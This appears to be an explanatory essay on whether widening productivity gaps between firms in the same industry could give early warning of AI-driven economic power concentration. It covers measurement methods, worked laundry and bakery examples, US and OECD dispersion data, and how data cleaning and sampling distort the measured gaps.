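# Productivity gaps between firms as an early warning of AI-driven power concentration

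## What the warning sign is supposed to show

Firms in the same industry differ a great deal in how much they produce from the same staff, machines and materials. One factory may get twice the output of its rival and may keep that lead for years. Economists call this spread productivity dispersion, or the productivity gap. They have found it in nearly every industry and country they have examined, and it existed long before AI.

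If AI lets a few firms pull ahead of their competitors, those firms' productivity should jump first. National productivity, the market shares of the biggest firms and the share of income that goes to workers should move later, once the leaders have had time to expand and the laggards to fail. Productivity gaps within industries could therefore show economic power starting to concentrate while the headline statistics still look ordinary.

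### Five laundries

Productivity is output divided by input. The simplest version is labour productivity, which is output or value added (sales minus bought-in materials) per worker or per hour worked. For example, an industry might have five commercial laundries with 100 workers each, where a worker washes 60 tonnes of linen a year at laundry A, 50 at B, 45 at C, 40 at D and 30 at E. A is the frontier firm, E is the laggard, and the ratio of their productivity is 2. Economists usually write such a gap as a difference in natural logarithms, here 0.69.

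Real industries have many more firms, so researchers often define the frontier as the top 5%. To keep one freak firm from setting the result, they compare the 90th percentile with the 10th (the 90-10 gap) or the 75th with the 25th (the interquartile gap). Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reported an average 90-10 gap of 0.651 among plants in narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, which makes the better plant 1.92 times as productive as the worse one. That figure is for total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all inputs combined:

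TFP = Y / (K^a × L^b × M^c)

Y is output, K capital, L labour and M materials. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of that input. TFP matters because it adjusts for capital, and laundry A might wash more per worker only because it bought bigger machines. But TFP is a residual, so any input the statistician misses is counted as efficiency, and Syverson calls it a measure of our ignorance. An AI system that a firm built for itself and never entered in its accounts as capital would look like a pure gain in TFP.

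Prices cause a different problem, because most datasets record sales instead of tonnes. Suppose A charges £1,000 a tonne and B, the only laundry near a large hospital, charges £1,200, and both have sales of £60,000 per worker. B's staff then wash a sixth less linen each. The two laundries have the same revenue productivity, which is based on sales, but A has higher physical productivity, which is based on quantities.

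B's price is a sign of market power, the ability to keep prices well above cost without losing customers to rivals. Economists gauge it by the markup, which is the price divided by marginal cost (the cost of washing one more tonne). Suppose all five laundries charge £1,000 a tonne, pay each worker £24,000 a year and spend £180 a tonne on energy and detergent. A's marginal cost is £580, so its markup is 1.72. E's marginal cost is £980, so it barely stays in business.

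Concentration is the share of an industry's sales held by its largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures it by adding up the squared market shares. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, explains that a value of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal firms. A value near 10,000 means that one firm has nearly all the sales. The five laundries start at an HHI of 2,099.

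Now laundry A adopts an AI system for scheduling and sorting, and its output per worker rises by a quarter, to 75 tonnes. At first it keeps the same customers and needs only 80 workers. Later it takes more than half the market, its rivals shrink and E closes. Prices and the total amount of linen stay the same throughout.

| | Before AI | A adopts AI | A wins customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes per worker, best laundry | 60 | 75 | 75 |
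| Tonnes per worker, worst laundry | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Ratio of best to worst | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| HHI | 2,099 | 2,099 | 3,610 |
| Tonnes per worker, whole industry | 45.0 | 46.9 | 57.7 |
| Wages as a share of value added | 65% | 62% | 51% |

In the middle column, the gap has widened by a quarter, concentration has not moved and the industry's productivity is up by 4%. The change would be too small to notice in national figures, where laundries are a tiny part of the total. The warning is supposed to come at this point. In the last column, E has closed and one firm dominates, but the gap is narrower than it was at the start, so an analyst who looked only then would think the industry had become more equal.

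### Four links from a gap to power

Laundry A now has economic power because it can set terms for customers, suppliers and workers, but it has no say over elections, courts or taxes. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They reserve "extreme" for cases in which AI helps a small group disempower most people in a way nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* likewise stresses durable control by a few over everyone else. A wide productivity gap falls far short of both descriptions.

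Four links have to hold for the gap to give early warning of power in this sense:

1. AI widens the productivity gaps inside industries.
2. The firms that pull ahead turn their lead into market share and profit.
3. The gaps widen before national productivity, concentration or the labour share moves.
4. Economic concentration becomes power over public decisions.

An analyst who gave each link a 70% chance, independently of the others, would put the whole chain at about 24%.

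There is some reason to expect AI to widen the productivity gaps between firms, but firms' reports up to early 2026 show little sign of it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, and that younger and more productive firms use it more. However, nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

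Historical evidence is stronger for the step from a productivity lead to market share. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) summarises work by the economist David Autor and colleagues on American "superstar firms", which use relatively few workers to serve large markets. The industries that became most concentrated also had the fastest productivity growth, the highest markups and the largest falls in labour's share of income. But a firm that wins customers by being better may still face competition, and *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power.

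American workers' share of income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, while profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP, Fortune (2026) reported. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the divergence to productivity gains that largely predate the AI boom. The productivity gap between firms therefore cannot serve simply as a sign that appears before these measures start to change. It would have to predict a further change, beyond a trend that began without AI.

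The link from money to public decisions is the weakest. The sociologist Michael Mann divided the sources of power into ideological, economic, military and political. *Extreme power concentration*, a forum post that applies this scheme to AI, notes that people can convert one kind of power into another, as when a businessman funds a politician. But it adds that the kinds are often surprisingly independent; for example, a powerful official may struggle to get rich. An article with the same title by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes a more drastic route. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government would lose its financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive. The article acknowledges that existing laws and institutions might hold, and that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP. It also discusses coups carried out with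 AI-controlled weapons, which would not need a productivity gap.

### Two futures for AI inside industries

*The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger (2023), describes three forks in the road for the economy, one of them about industrial concentration. It also explains what it would mean for the productivity gap between firms to widen or close.

On one path, only the largest firms use AI intensively in their core business, and they become more productive, more profitable and larger than their competitors. This might happen partly because of cost. Training a leading model costs a great deal up front (more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), and running it costs more, an estimated $700,000 a day. Large firms also hold more data, because they have more customers. Even if AI were cheap, it might help large firms most by making complicated organisations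 easier to coordinate, since small firms have few coordination problems.

On the other path, open-source models give small businesses technology they could never have afforded, and some of them catch up with or overtake larger rivals. Brynjolfsson and Unger cited a Google memo, leaked in May 2023, in which a researcher argued that open models were faster and easier to customise than proprietary ones and could end up dominating them. They added that if AI encourages innovation by many independent people, more of them might prefer owning a small firm to working for a large one.

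The productivity gap between firms is worth watching because, where large firms are already the most productive, it should grow on the concentrating path and shrink on the other. Brynjolfsson and Unger thought the concentrating path was the one of least resistance, but this was a judgement about policy and incentives, and they did not estimate how likely that path was. They also did not propose using the gap to tell which path the economy is on.

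Their reasons also concern two groups of firms. The cost of training applies to AI developers, which build AI systems, and the advantage in coordination applies to AI users, which buy or apply them. A productivity gap among laundries can only reflect what happens among users. If all five laundries rented the same system from one developer, and the developer kept raising the rent, the gap would stay the same while more of the laundries' money went to the developer.

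### What a usable indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a statistic that reliably changes before the outcome people want to foresee. For the productivity gap, that implies four tests.

To serve as an early warning, the productivity gap must widen before concentration or the labour share moves, and the data must be published early enough for someone to act. The US government's experimental series on these gaps, the Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)*, ends in 2021 for manufacturing and 2017 for retail. On present schedules, if the gap widened two years before those changes, analysts would see it only after the changes had happened.

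The warning sign must rarely miss. It misses when power concentrates but the productivity gap between firms does not widen, as in the example of the rented laundry software.

The warning sign must seldom raise false alarms, but many ordinary events also widen the productivity gap. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation, Productivity Dispersion, and Productivity Growth*, list recessions, deregulation and frictions that stop efficient firms from growing. Because lasting concentration is presumably rare, even a fairly low false alarm rate can make most warnings wrong. Suppose that 10 industries out of 100 are heading for lasting concentration. A measure that flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the other 90 catches 80% of the real cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones, but 18 of its 26 warnings are wrong.

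Finally, the analyst must be able to trace the change to AI, which is hard because the effect is likely to be small. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the following three years. If the plant at the 90th percentile got that whole gain and the plant at the 10th got none, Syverson's ratio would rise from 1.92 to 1.95. That change would be too small to distinguish from differences between industries and ordinary business-cycle swings. The gain might be much bigger at a handful of firms, which is the case the indicator is meant to detect, but then an analyst needs data on those firms and their use of AI.

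### Who has read the gap as a signal

Several authors have used productivity dispersion as an indicator, though not of AI-driven power. Foster and colleagues proposed it, together with the entry of new firms and productivity growth, as an indirect indicator of innovation, so a widening gap can be a good sign. The think tank Equitable Growth, in *Another take on declining productivity growth in high-income countries*, interpreted the widening gap between firms in rich countries as a sign of a breakdown in diffusion, the spread of know-how from leading firms to the rest. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* uses Syverson's ratio as a baseline for the risk that weaker companies lose out to competitors.

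24/7 Wall St.'s *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?* (2026) reported that revenue per employee had risen 20% since early 2023 at the seven largest American technology companies and fallen 14% at the smaller companies that make up the Russell 2000 share index. The article took this as evidence that the gains from AI are narrowly concentrated. But it compares chip designers and cloud providers with regional banks and restaurants, so it shows a gap between industries. It also uses revenue, which rises with prices as well as with efficiency.

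*The AI Power Disparity Index*, which aims to measure AI-driven power, treats power as a relation between two actors. It distinguishes an actor's resources, such as data, computing power, money and expertise, from the means of using them to influence someone else. It also repeats a warning from the literature on power against reducing power to resources such as money. A productivity gap is even further removed from power than money is, since a firm still has to turn its efficiency into profit.

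No published work appears to propose productivity gaps between firms in the same industry as an early warning of AI-driven power concentration. There is demand for such a warning. *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, which announced Longview's 2026 call for proposals, listed "situation monitoring" among twelve areas the funder wanted to support.

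## Measuring productivity gaps within an industry

To measure a productivity gap, an analyst has to choose a unit, an industry, a productivity measure, a price adjustment, a pair of percentiles and a set of weights, and different choices give very different results. *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (Syverson, 2004) is the original source of the 1.92 ratio between plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles, which describes American manufacturing in 1977. *Dispersion in Dispersion* (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found an average 90-10 log gap of 1.078, or a ratio of 2.9, for 1997–2016. The gap between plants did widen over those decades, but probably by much less than the difference between these two ratios, most of which seems to come from how the studies measured productivity gaps.

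### Choosing what to compare

The unit can be a plant (a single factory, shop or office), as in both studies, or a whole firm. The firm seems the natural unit for this indicator because firms hold economic power, but a large firm may operate in several industries at once, and statistical offices collect much of their data on output and hours plant by plant.

The industry should be narrow enough that its members make similar things. Syverson divided manufacturing into 443 industries, and Cunningham and colleagues divided it into 86. Both sets are called "four-digit" industries, but they differ because the US has since replaced the codes Syverson used. One of the 86 is beverages, which includes ice, bottled water, beer and spirits, whereas ice makers had their own industry in Syverson's data. Some of the wider gap that Cunningham and colleagues found probably comes from comparing dissimilar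 producers, such as distillers and ice makers.

Productivity gaps vary widely in size between industries, even narrowly defined ones. Syverson found smaller gaps where customers can easily switch between producers. Ice is costly to transport, for example, so an inefficient ice maker can survive if more efficient rivals are far away. An analyst therefore learns more from tracking one industry's gap over time than from ranking industries by gap size.

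In logs, labour productivity is:

ln LP = ln Q − ln H

Q is output and H is hours worked. TFP subtracts the other inputs as well:

ln TFP = ln Q − a_K ln K − a_L ln H − a_M ln M − a_E ln E

K is capital, M is materials and E is energy. Each weight is usually that input's share of total costs, so if wages make up 30% of costs, a_L is 0.3. Cost shares are good weights only if firms keep their costs as low as possible, gain nothing from size and can adjust their inputs freely. Syverson warns that the method breaks down when adjusting inputs is expensive. This would clearly apply to a firm halfway through reorganising around AI and paying for both its old staff and its new systems.

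The measured gap also depends on which cost shares the analyst uses. The ratio of 1.92 uses average shares for each industry, but Syverson's ratio for the same plants was about 2.7 when calculated with each plant's own shares. The same results include an interquartile gap in value added per hour of 0.653, which is easy to confuse with the 90-10 TFP gap of 0.651.

Cunningham and colleagues measured output as gross output, the full value of what a plant makes, including the materials it buys. They avoided value added partly because no market exists for it and partly because it can be negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm.

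The analyst then divides sales by a price index so that inflation does not count as productivity. Statisticians rarely have an index for each firm, so they use one for the industry, and the result is called revenue productivity.

### Ten bakeries

Suppose an industry consists of ten bakeries, each a separate firm with one plant. The table ranks them by output per hour. The fourth column shows each bakery's log productivity minus the industry average of 3.76.

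| Bakery | Output per hour (£) | Natural log | Log minus the mean | Hours worked (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3.00 | −0.76 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 3.22 | −0.54 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 3.40 | −0.36 | 30 |
| D | 35 | 3.56 | −0.20 | 60 |
| E | 40 | 3.69 | −0.07 | 90 |
| F | 45 | 3.81 | 0.05 | 120 |
| G | 50 | 3.91 | 0.15 | 100 |
| H | 60 | 4.09 | 0.33 | 40 |
| I | 75 | 4.32 | 0.56 | 20 |
| J | 100 | 4.61 | 0.85 | 10 |

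With ten firms, a common rule puts the 25th percentile at the third bakery and the 75th at the eighth, so the interquartile gap is 0.33 − (−0.36) = 0.69. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a log gap turns it into a ratio. Here e^0.69 is 2.0, consistent with H making twice as much per hour as C.

The same rule puts the 10th percentile halfway between A and B, at −0.65, and the 90th halfway between I and J, at 0.70. The 90-10 gap is 1.35, a ratio of 3.9.

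Subtracting the mean has no effect on the gap in a single industry, because it moves every bakery by the same amount. Using a single price index for all ten bakeries leaves the gap unchanged for the same reason. Subtracting the mean matters when an analyst wants to pool bakeries with steelworks, or to see where one plant stands relative to its industry.

So far every bakery has counted equally, although F has twelve times as many hours as A. The alternative is to weight the bakeries by hours, which means lining up all 500,000 hours of work in order of productivity and taking the percentiles of hours. The 25th percentile then falls at bakery E and the 75th at G, so the interquartile ratio drops from 2.0 to 1.25. The 90-10 ratio drops from 3.9 to 2.0. The unweighted gap describes the range of businesses, including tiny ones, while the weighted gap describes the range of workplaces that people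 work in.

Now suppose AI doubles J's output per hour to £200. The interquartile gap does not change, weighted or unweighted. Nor does the weighted 90-10 gap, because J accounts for only 2% of the industry's hours. The unweighted 90-10 ratio rises from 3.9 to 5.5, but only because there are just ten firms. With a thousand bakeries, it would hardly move. An analyst worried about one or two firms pulling away therefore needs a measure of the extreme top, such as the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles.

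Finally, H may beat C partly because of its equipment. Suppose H has three times as much machinery per hour as C and uses twice the flour and energy. If materials are 50% of the industry's costs, labour 30%, capital 15% and energy 5%, the gap in TFP is:

0.69 − (0.5 × 0.69) − (0.15 × 1.10) − (0.05 × 0.69) = 0.15

This is a ratio of only 1.16. Much of H's lead in output per hour came from each worker processing more flour. Differences like this are why gaps in TFP are usually much smaller than gaps in gross output per hour.

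### The official American series

The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau use the same procedure on a much larger scale to produce the US Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP). These statistics cover all 86 manufacturing industries annually from 1987 to 2021 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024).

The main source is a yearly Census Bureau survey of 50,000 to 70,000 factories. It always includes the largest ones and takes a sample of the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the statisticians then build the gap:

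1. They take each factory's shipments, adjust them for resales and changes in stocks, and divide by a price index.
2. They add up the hours that production workers worked and an estimate for other staff.
3. For TFP, they estimate each factory's capital from its past investment, and they add materials and energy.
4. They subtract the industry's mean for that year, and give extra weight to the kinds of small factory that the survey tends to leave out.
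5. They compute the gaps for each industry. The published averages count every industry equally, however small it is.

The inputs used to calculate TFP leave out most purchased services. Cunningham and colleagues explain that firms often buy these through headquarters, which makes it hard to compare their factories with independent ones. An AI subscription would probably be among the missing inputs, and would then inflate measured TFP.

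The next table shows the average interquartile gap for selected years. The weighted figures use hours as weights for output per hour and combined inputs as weights for TFP.

| | 1987 | 1997 | 2007 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, unweighted | 0.850 | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.995 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Output per hour, weighted | 0.754 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.930 | 0.883 | 0.911 | 0.937 |
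| TFP, unweighted | 0.462 | 0.454 | 0.525 | 0.534 | 0.494 | 0.543 | 0.532 |
| TFP, weighted | 0.457 | 0.447 | 0.482 | 0.492 | 0.490 | 0.499 | 0.489 |

The weighted gap in output per hour rose steadily from 0.754 in 1987 to 0.937 in 2021, so the ratio went from about 2.1 to 2.6. The weighted gap in TFP rose only from 0.457 to 0.489, and its ratio from 1.58 to 1.63. An analyst who tracked only TFP would have seen very little of the divergence between factories. The most likely reason the two measures differ is that the leading factories came to use more machinery and materials per hour, rather than becoming much better at using them.

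Cunningham and colleagues found that between 1997 and 2016, the unweighted gap in TFP between the 99th and 90th percentiles grew by about 0.4, while the interquartile gap grew by only about 0.1. The gap between the 10th and 1st percentiles showed no upward trend. If AI helps a handful of firms most, the effect should appear first in the 99-90 gap, which DiSP now includes for every manufacturing industry. But a single misreported figure also distorts estimates most at the extreme top of the distribution.

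Averages over 86 industries are much steadier than the figures for any one of them. In beverages, the interquartile TFP ratio rose from 2.05 in 1987 to 2.61 in 1988 and fell back to 1.99 in 1989. It peaked at 3.26 in 2000 and fell to 1.80 by 2021. In truck trailers and vehicle bodies, it stayed between 1.22 and 1.51 for 35 years. An alarm set at a ratio of 2 would have flagged beverages in most years but never truck trailers. The ranking of industries also changes a lot from year to year. In the unweighted figures for output per hour, only 41% of the industries in the middle fifth in a given year had been in it the year before. Weighting by hours raised this to 56%.

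The business cycle also affects productivity gaps. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that when the national unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, the unweighted interquartile TFP gap widened by about 0.011, nearly as much as its usual upward trend adds in three years. The unweighted gap in output per hour narrowed by about 0.012.

Adjusting for obvious differences between factories does little to narrow the measured productivity gap. The state where a factory is located, its size and its age each explain less than 2% of the variation in productivity within an industry. Most of the gap comes from other differences between individual factories, such as management, technology, prices or errors in their data.

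The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity in the Retail Trade Sector* (2025) extended the series to 27 retail industries, with data for every five years from 1987 to 2017. It reports sales per hour separately for stores and firms. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2025), in *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion*, found that the gap between stores at the bottom and in the middle grew over those thirty years. But when they weighted stores by number of employees, the gaps in the middle of the distribution shrank. They think this is because more and more retail activity takes place in chain stores, which are about equally productive wherever they are. Large chains can therefore take over a sector while the weighted gap narrows.

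DiSP does not cover software, finance, law or most other office work, so an analyst tracking those industries would have to estimate productivity gaps from other data.

### What can distort the gap

The Census Bureau draws a new sample for its survey every five years, in years ending in 4 and 9. When a new sample began in 2019, the unweighted gap in output per hour fell from 0.995 to 0.853. That one-year fall would cancel about 35 years of the trend that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against reading too much into short-term changes, because factories rotate in and out of the sample.

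Rotation is probably not the whole explanation, though. The gap moved by only 0.015 at each of the restarts in 2009 and 2014, and it rebounded to 0.957 in 2020, when the 2019 sample was still in use. The pandemic may have contributed to that rebound.

A jump caused by sample rotation occurs in a year ending in 4 or 9 and is much smaller in the weighted series, because the largest factories are in every sample. The 2019 fall fits this pattern. The weighted gap in output per hour fell by 0.047, a third as much as the unweighted gap, and the weighted TFP gap fell by only 0.002. Approved researchers can check further by using confidential factory-level data to recompute the gap only for factories in both the old and new samples.

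Factories leave questions blank and make mistakes, so the Census Bureau edits their answers and fills in the missing ones. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared what factories originally reported in the manufacturing censuses of 2002, 2007 and 2012 with the cleaned data that economists normally use. At least one of four figures (shipments, capital, payroll and materials) differed for about 80% of factories. Cleaning halved the standard deviation of revenue TFP and cut the interquartile gap by almost as much, so its effect went well beyond a few outliers.

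Some of this cleaning must be right, because the form asks for amounts in thousands of dollars, and a respondent who overlooks this will report sales a thousand times too high. But some of it may erase real differences. For about a third of factories, the Bureau estimated materials or shipments from a regression, which tends to make factories look more alike than they are. Rotemberg and White say they cannot be certain whether the cleaned data are closer to the truth.

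Economists often go further and drop the most extreme factories. Rotemberg and White found that factories whose figures a Census analyst had personally verified were about twice as common among the dropped ones. This is a serious problem for an indicator meant to find unusually productive firms.

The official series has the same weakness. *Manufacturing Dispersion* (2025) found that cleaning methods strongly affect estimates of the productivity gap in the annual survey behind DiSP, and that methods good enough for national totals may not be good enough for measuring spread. Cunningham and colleagues kept the filled-in values, although earlier research suggests that these values make the gap look too small.

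An analyst can detect the effect of cleaning by computing the gap twice, with and without the filled-in values. Cleaning may also be responsible if the gap changes when the Bureau changes its editing rules, or narrows as more factories leave questions blank. Comparisons between countries are especially risky. India's statistical office did not edit its factory data, so part of the difference between Indian and American gaps may come from cleaning.

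**Reporting error.** Some reporting errors are plausible enough to survive data cleaning. Bils, Klenow and Ruane (2020), in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, looked for them by comparing growth in sales with growth in inputs. Suppose a factory sells £40 million of goods a year but always overstates its sales by £10 million, which makes it look more productive than it is. If it then uses 10% more of every input and sells 10% more, its reported sales rise from £50 million to £54 million, or only 8%, because the overstatement does not grow. So if factories that look highly productive report weak sales growth when they add inputs, that is a sign of reporting error.

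Uncorrected data from 1978–2013 implied that American manufacturing could produce about 123% more if inputs moved to wherever they earned the most. The corrected figure was about 49%. The uncorrected data also implied that the allocation of inputs had become much less efficient over the period, but most of this decline disappeared after the correction. So errors may account for a good part of the apparent widening of gaps in revenue TFP.

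Cunningham and colleagues point to contrary evidence from the economist Ryan Decker and coauthors, who found that gaps in labour productivity widened in the government's administrative records as well as in the survey. Both findings could be right, because TFP depends on figures for capital and materials, which leave more room for error than sales and employment do. For an early warning, a widening labour productivity gap that also appears in administrative records is better evidence than a widening TFP gap from a survey alone.

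**Multi-plant firms.** If one company owned both bakery A and bakery J, the gap between them would not show whether one firm was gaining on another. *Good Dispersion, Bad Dispersion* (2019) found that, in American manufacturing, most of the spread in what an extra unit of input earns is between plants of the same firm. One harmless cause is that firms may modernise their plants one at a time to avoid expensive borrowing, which leaves some plants ahead of others for a few years. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (2017), which surveyed 32,000 factories, found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm.

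An analyst can check whether the distinction between plants and firms matters by computing the productivity gap for each. A widening gap between plants doesn't mean that firms are diverging unless the gap between firms is widening too. The DiSP retail data allow this comparison because they include separate gaps for stores and firms, along with the share of the variation that comes from differences between stores of the same firm. The manufacturing data don't allow it because they cover only plants.

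**Profit shifting.** A company that operates in several countries can record its sales or profits where taxes are low. Suppose the owner of bakery I starts selling its bread to a subsidiary in a low-tax country for 20% less than the normal price, and the subsidiary resells it at full price. The bakery's recorded output per hour falls from £75 to £60, although the bakers work as before, and the 90-10 ratio among the ten bakeries falls from 3.9 to 3.5. The subsidiary may have large sales and few employees, which would make it look very productive in its own country's statistics.

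If the owner charged the bakery a brand fee instead, sales per hour would not change, but value added would fall. Gross output per hour is therefore less affected by fees, though artificially low prices still distort it. A sudden change in measured productivity with no matching change in hours or the number of loaves is a clue to either practice, especially after a change in tax law. An analyst can also recompute the gap using only firms without foreign subsidiaries, but that leaves out many of the largest firms, whose productivity matters most for a warning about power concentration.

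## How far the gaps widened before generative AI, and why

In most rich countries with good data, the productivity gap between firms widened during the 2000s and 2010s, before firms could use generative AI. Further widening is therefore weak evidence of AI's influence unless analysts know how fast the gap was already growing and why. The causes are worth separating because AI could reinforce some and undo others.

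### The global top 5% and everyone else

The best-known evidence comes from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In *The Best versus the Rest*, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019) used company accounts from 24 member countries for 1997–2014, leaving out farming, finance and firms that averaged 20 employees or fewer. In each broad ("two-digit") industry, such as basic metals, they ranked firms from all 24 countries together by productivity each year and called the top 5% the global frontier. A typical industry had about 80 frontier firms, while retail and construction had 400 to 500.

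Between 2001 and 2013, value added per worker grew by 2.8% a year in manufacturing and 3.6% in services at frontier firms, but by only 0.6% and 0.4% at all other firms. Over those twelve years, the ratio of frontier firms' value added per worker to other firms' rose by about 30% in manufacturing and 47% in services. In 2013, the average frontier manufacturer produced about 3.6 times as much value added per worker as the average laggard, which implies a ratio of about 2.8 in 2001.

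Three-quarters of the widening had taken place by 2007. According to the OECD's *The best versus the rest*, an earlier version of the paper, labour productivity at the frontier grew by 4–5% a year from 2001 to 2007 and then by about 1% a year. At other firms, growth fell from about 1% a year to zero. Projecting the 2001–2007 trend forward would therefore have greatly overestimated the divergence after the financial crisis.

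In manufacturing, the productivity gap between frontier firms and laggards widened entirely because of revenue TFP. Frontier firms' capital per worker grew slightly more slowly than laggards'. In services, capital per worker diverged too, but TFP contributed more to the gap before the crisis. Andrews and colleagues estimated that rising markups accounted for less than a third of the widening, and only in services.

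The American factory statistics show a large widening in the 99-90 gap in TFP, which fits the OECD result. Their interquartile gap in TFP widened much less than the one in output per hour, but it compares fairly ordinary factories, whereas the OECD study compares a small elite with everyone else.

Peter Gal and another OECD economist, Christophe André, later extended the calculation to 2020. The gap kept widening until the pandemic, according to the OECD's *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth* (2024). But growth at the frontier seems to have slowed in the past decade or so, according to *A policy framework for reviving productivity growth* (André, Gal and Pereira, 2024). *Rewiring Europe* (2026), a policy paper, reports instead that frontier growth has stayed fairly robust and may even have accelerated recently. The two accounts may describe different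 years, but the uncertainty complicates any baseline. If the frontier had already sped up before firms adopted AI, an analyst who assumed a slowing trend would credit AI with too much.

### Leaders that change every year

Andrews and colleagues chose the top 5% of firms afresh every year, so the frontier growth rate of 3.6% compares each year's best firms with the previous year's, and some of them are different companies. The rate does not mean that any one firm grew by 3.6%.

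The ten bakeries from the previous section show the effect. Suppose the frontier is the single most productive bakery, bakery J, at £100 an hour. Next year bakery J has a fire and falls to £80, while bakery I installs new ovens and rises from £75 to £110. The frontier has grown by 10%, although last year's leader lost a fifth of its productivity. The frontier can even rise when no bakery makes a lasting improvement. If luck becomes more variable from year to year, the luckiest bakery each year will have higher productivity, and it may be a different bakery each time.

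Andrews and colleagues tested for this by ranking firms on three-year averages, and the gap still widened. In services, the share of firms on the TFP frontier that had been there a year earlier rose from 48% in 2001–2003 to 55% in 2011–2013. Newcomers also came increasingly from just below the frontier, as the share of frontier firms that had been in the top fifth the year before rose from 69% to 77%. Even so, close to half of the frontier firms were still new each year. Re-selection is therefore a reasonable way to track what the best firms can do, but a poor way to identify the lasting control by a small group that the warning is about.

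Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, showed that the gap between leaders and followers depends on how leaders are chosen. They studied American listed manufacturers from 1987 to 2022 and defined leaders as the top 10% of firms in each narrow industry. When they ranked firms by employment or revenue, leaders and followers grew together until 2007 and then stalled together. When they ranked firms by productivity, they reproduced the OECD pattern, with leaders still growing and the rest stagnating. But the productivity leaders were smaller firms with little of their industry's employment or sales, and the firms in this group changed often.

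This weakens the step from a productivity lead to market share, the second link in the argument for the indicator. In American manufacturing, the firms that pulled ahead mostly lacked economic weight. Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable. Andrews and colleagues found that frontier firms gained sales relative to laggards, especially in services, although employment in the two groups followed similar trends. Their frontier group also included Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. To deal with this ambiguity, an analyst can compute one gap between the most productive firms and the rest and another between the largest firms and the rest, though only the second bears directly on power.

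### What the Orbis database leaves out

The OECD accounts come from Orbis, a commercial database that the publisher Bureau van Dijk compiles from credit-rating agencies, central banks and financial data firms. Its coverage reflects the needs of its customers, who mostly want to compare companies' finances.

Orbis over-represents larger firms in most countries, and its American data cover mainly listed companies. It therefore probably includes the most productive American firms but misses most American laggards, so "the rest" are largely European and Asian firms. Part of the measured divergence could be a gap between big American companies and mid-sized European ones rather than between competitors in one national market.

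Coverage also grew over time, as Orbis added smaller firms. If Andrews and colleagues had defined the frontier as the top 5% of a growing sample, weaker firms would have entered it and lowered its average. To avoid this, they fixed the number of frontier firms in each industry. But the new small firms then counted as laggards, and could have widened the gap artificially by lowering the laggards' average. Two checks suggest that this was not the main cause. The gap also widened when they let the frontier grow with the sample, and productivity in the national accounts, which do not depend on Orbis, moved much like productivity at the laggards.

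The database also has few firms at the level of detail an indicator needs. The median two-digit industry contained about 2,000 firms across the 24 countries, but the median four-digit industry contained only 130. Within a single country and year, it contained six, which is too few to calculate a useful top 5%.

### National records from sixteen countries

*The Great Divergence(s)*, by Berlingieri, Blanchenay and Criscuolo, avoided several of these problems by using official records. Researchers in each of 16 countries ran the same OECD computer program on confidential data about individual firms and sent back only summary statistics. The French data covered about 820,000 firms a year. Where a survey reached only some firms, the researchers reweighted it using the national business register. Italy's survey, for example, included 11% of firms and 52% of jobs. The 16 countries included France,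 Japan, Canada and Australia, but not the United States, the United Kingdom or Germany.

Between 2001 and 2012, the average 90-10 log gap in value added per worker rose from 1.42 to 1.87 in manufacturing and from 1.74 to 2.43 in services. This means that value added per worker at the 90th-percentile firm went from 4 to 6.5 times that of the 10th-percentile firm in manufacturing, and from 6 to 11 times in services. These averages exaggerate the change because some countries joined the data only later in the period. When Berlingieri and colleagues compared each industry in each country only with its own past, the log gap widened by roughly 0.1.

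They then split the gap at the median firm. The gap between the middle and the bottom (50-10) grew steadily from 2000. The gap between the top and the middle (90-50) was flat until 2005, then rose, levelled off during the financial crisis and rose again from 2010. According to the summary of the published version, *The great divergence(s)*, dispersion increased mainly because of the bottom of the distribution, and the top diverged only in services and only after 2005.

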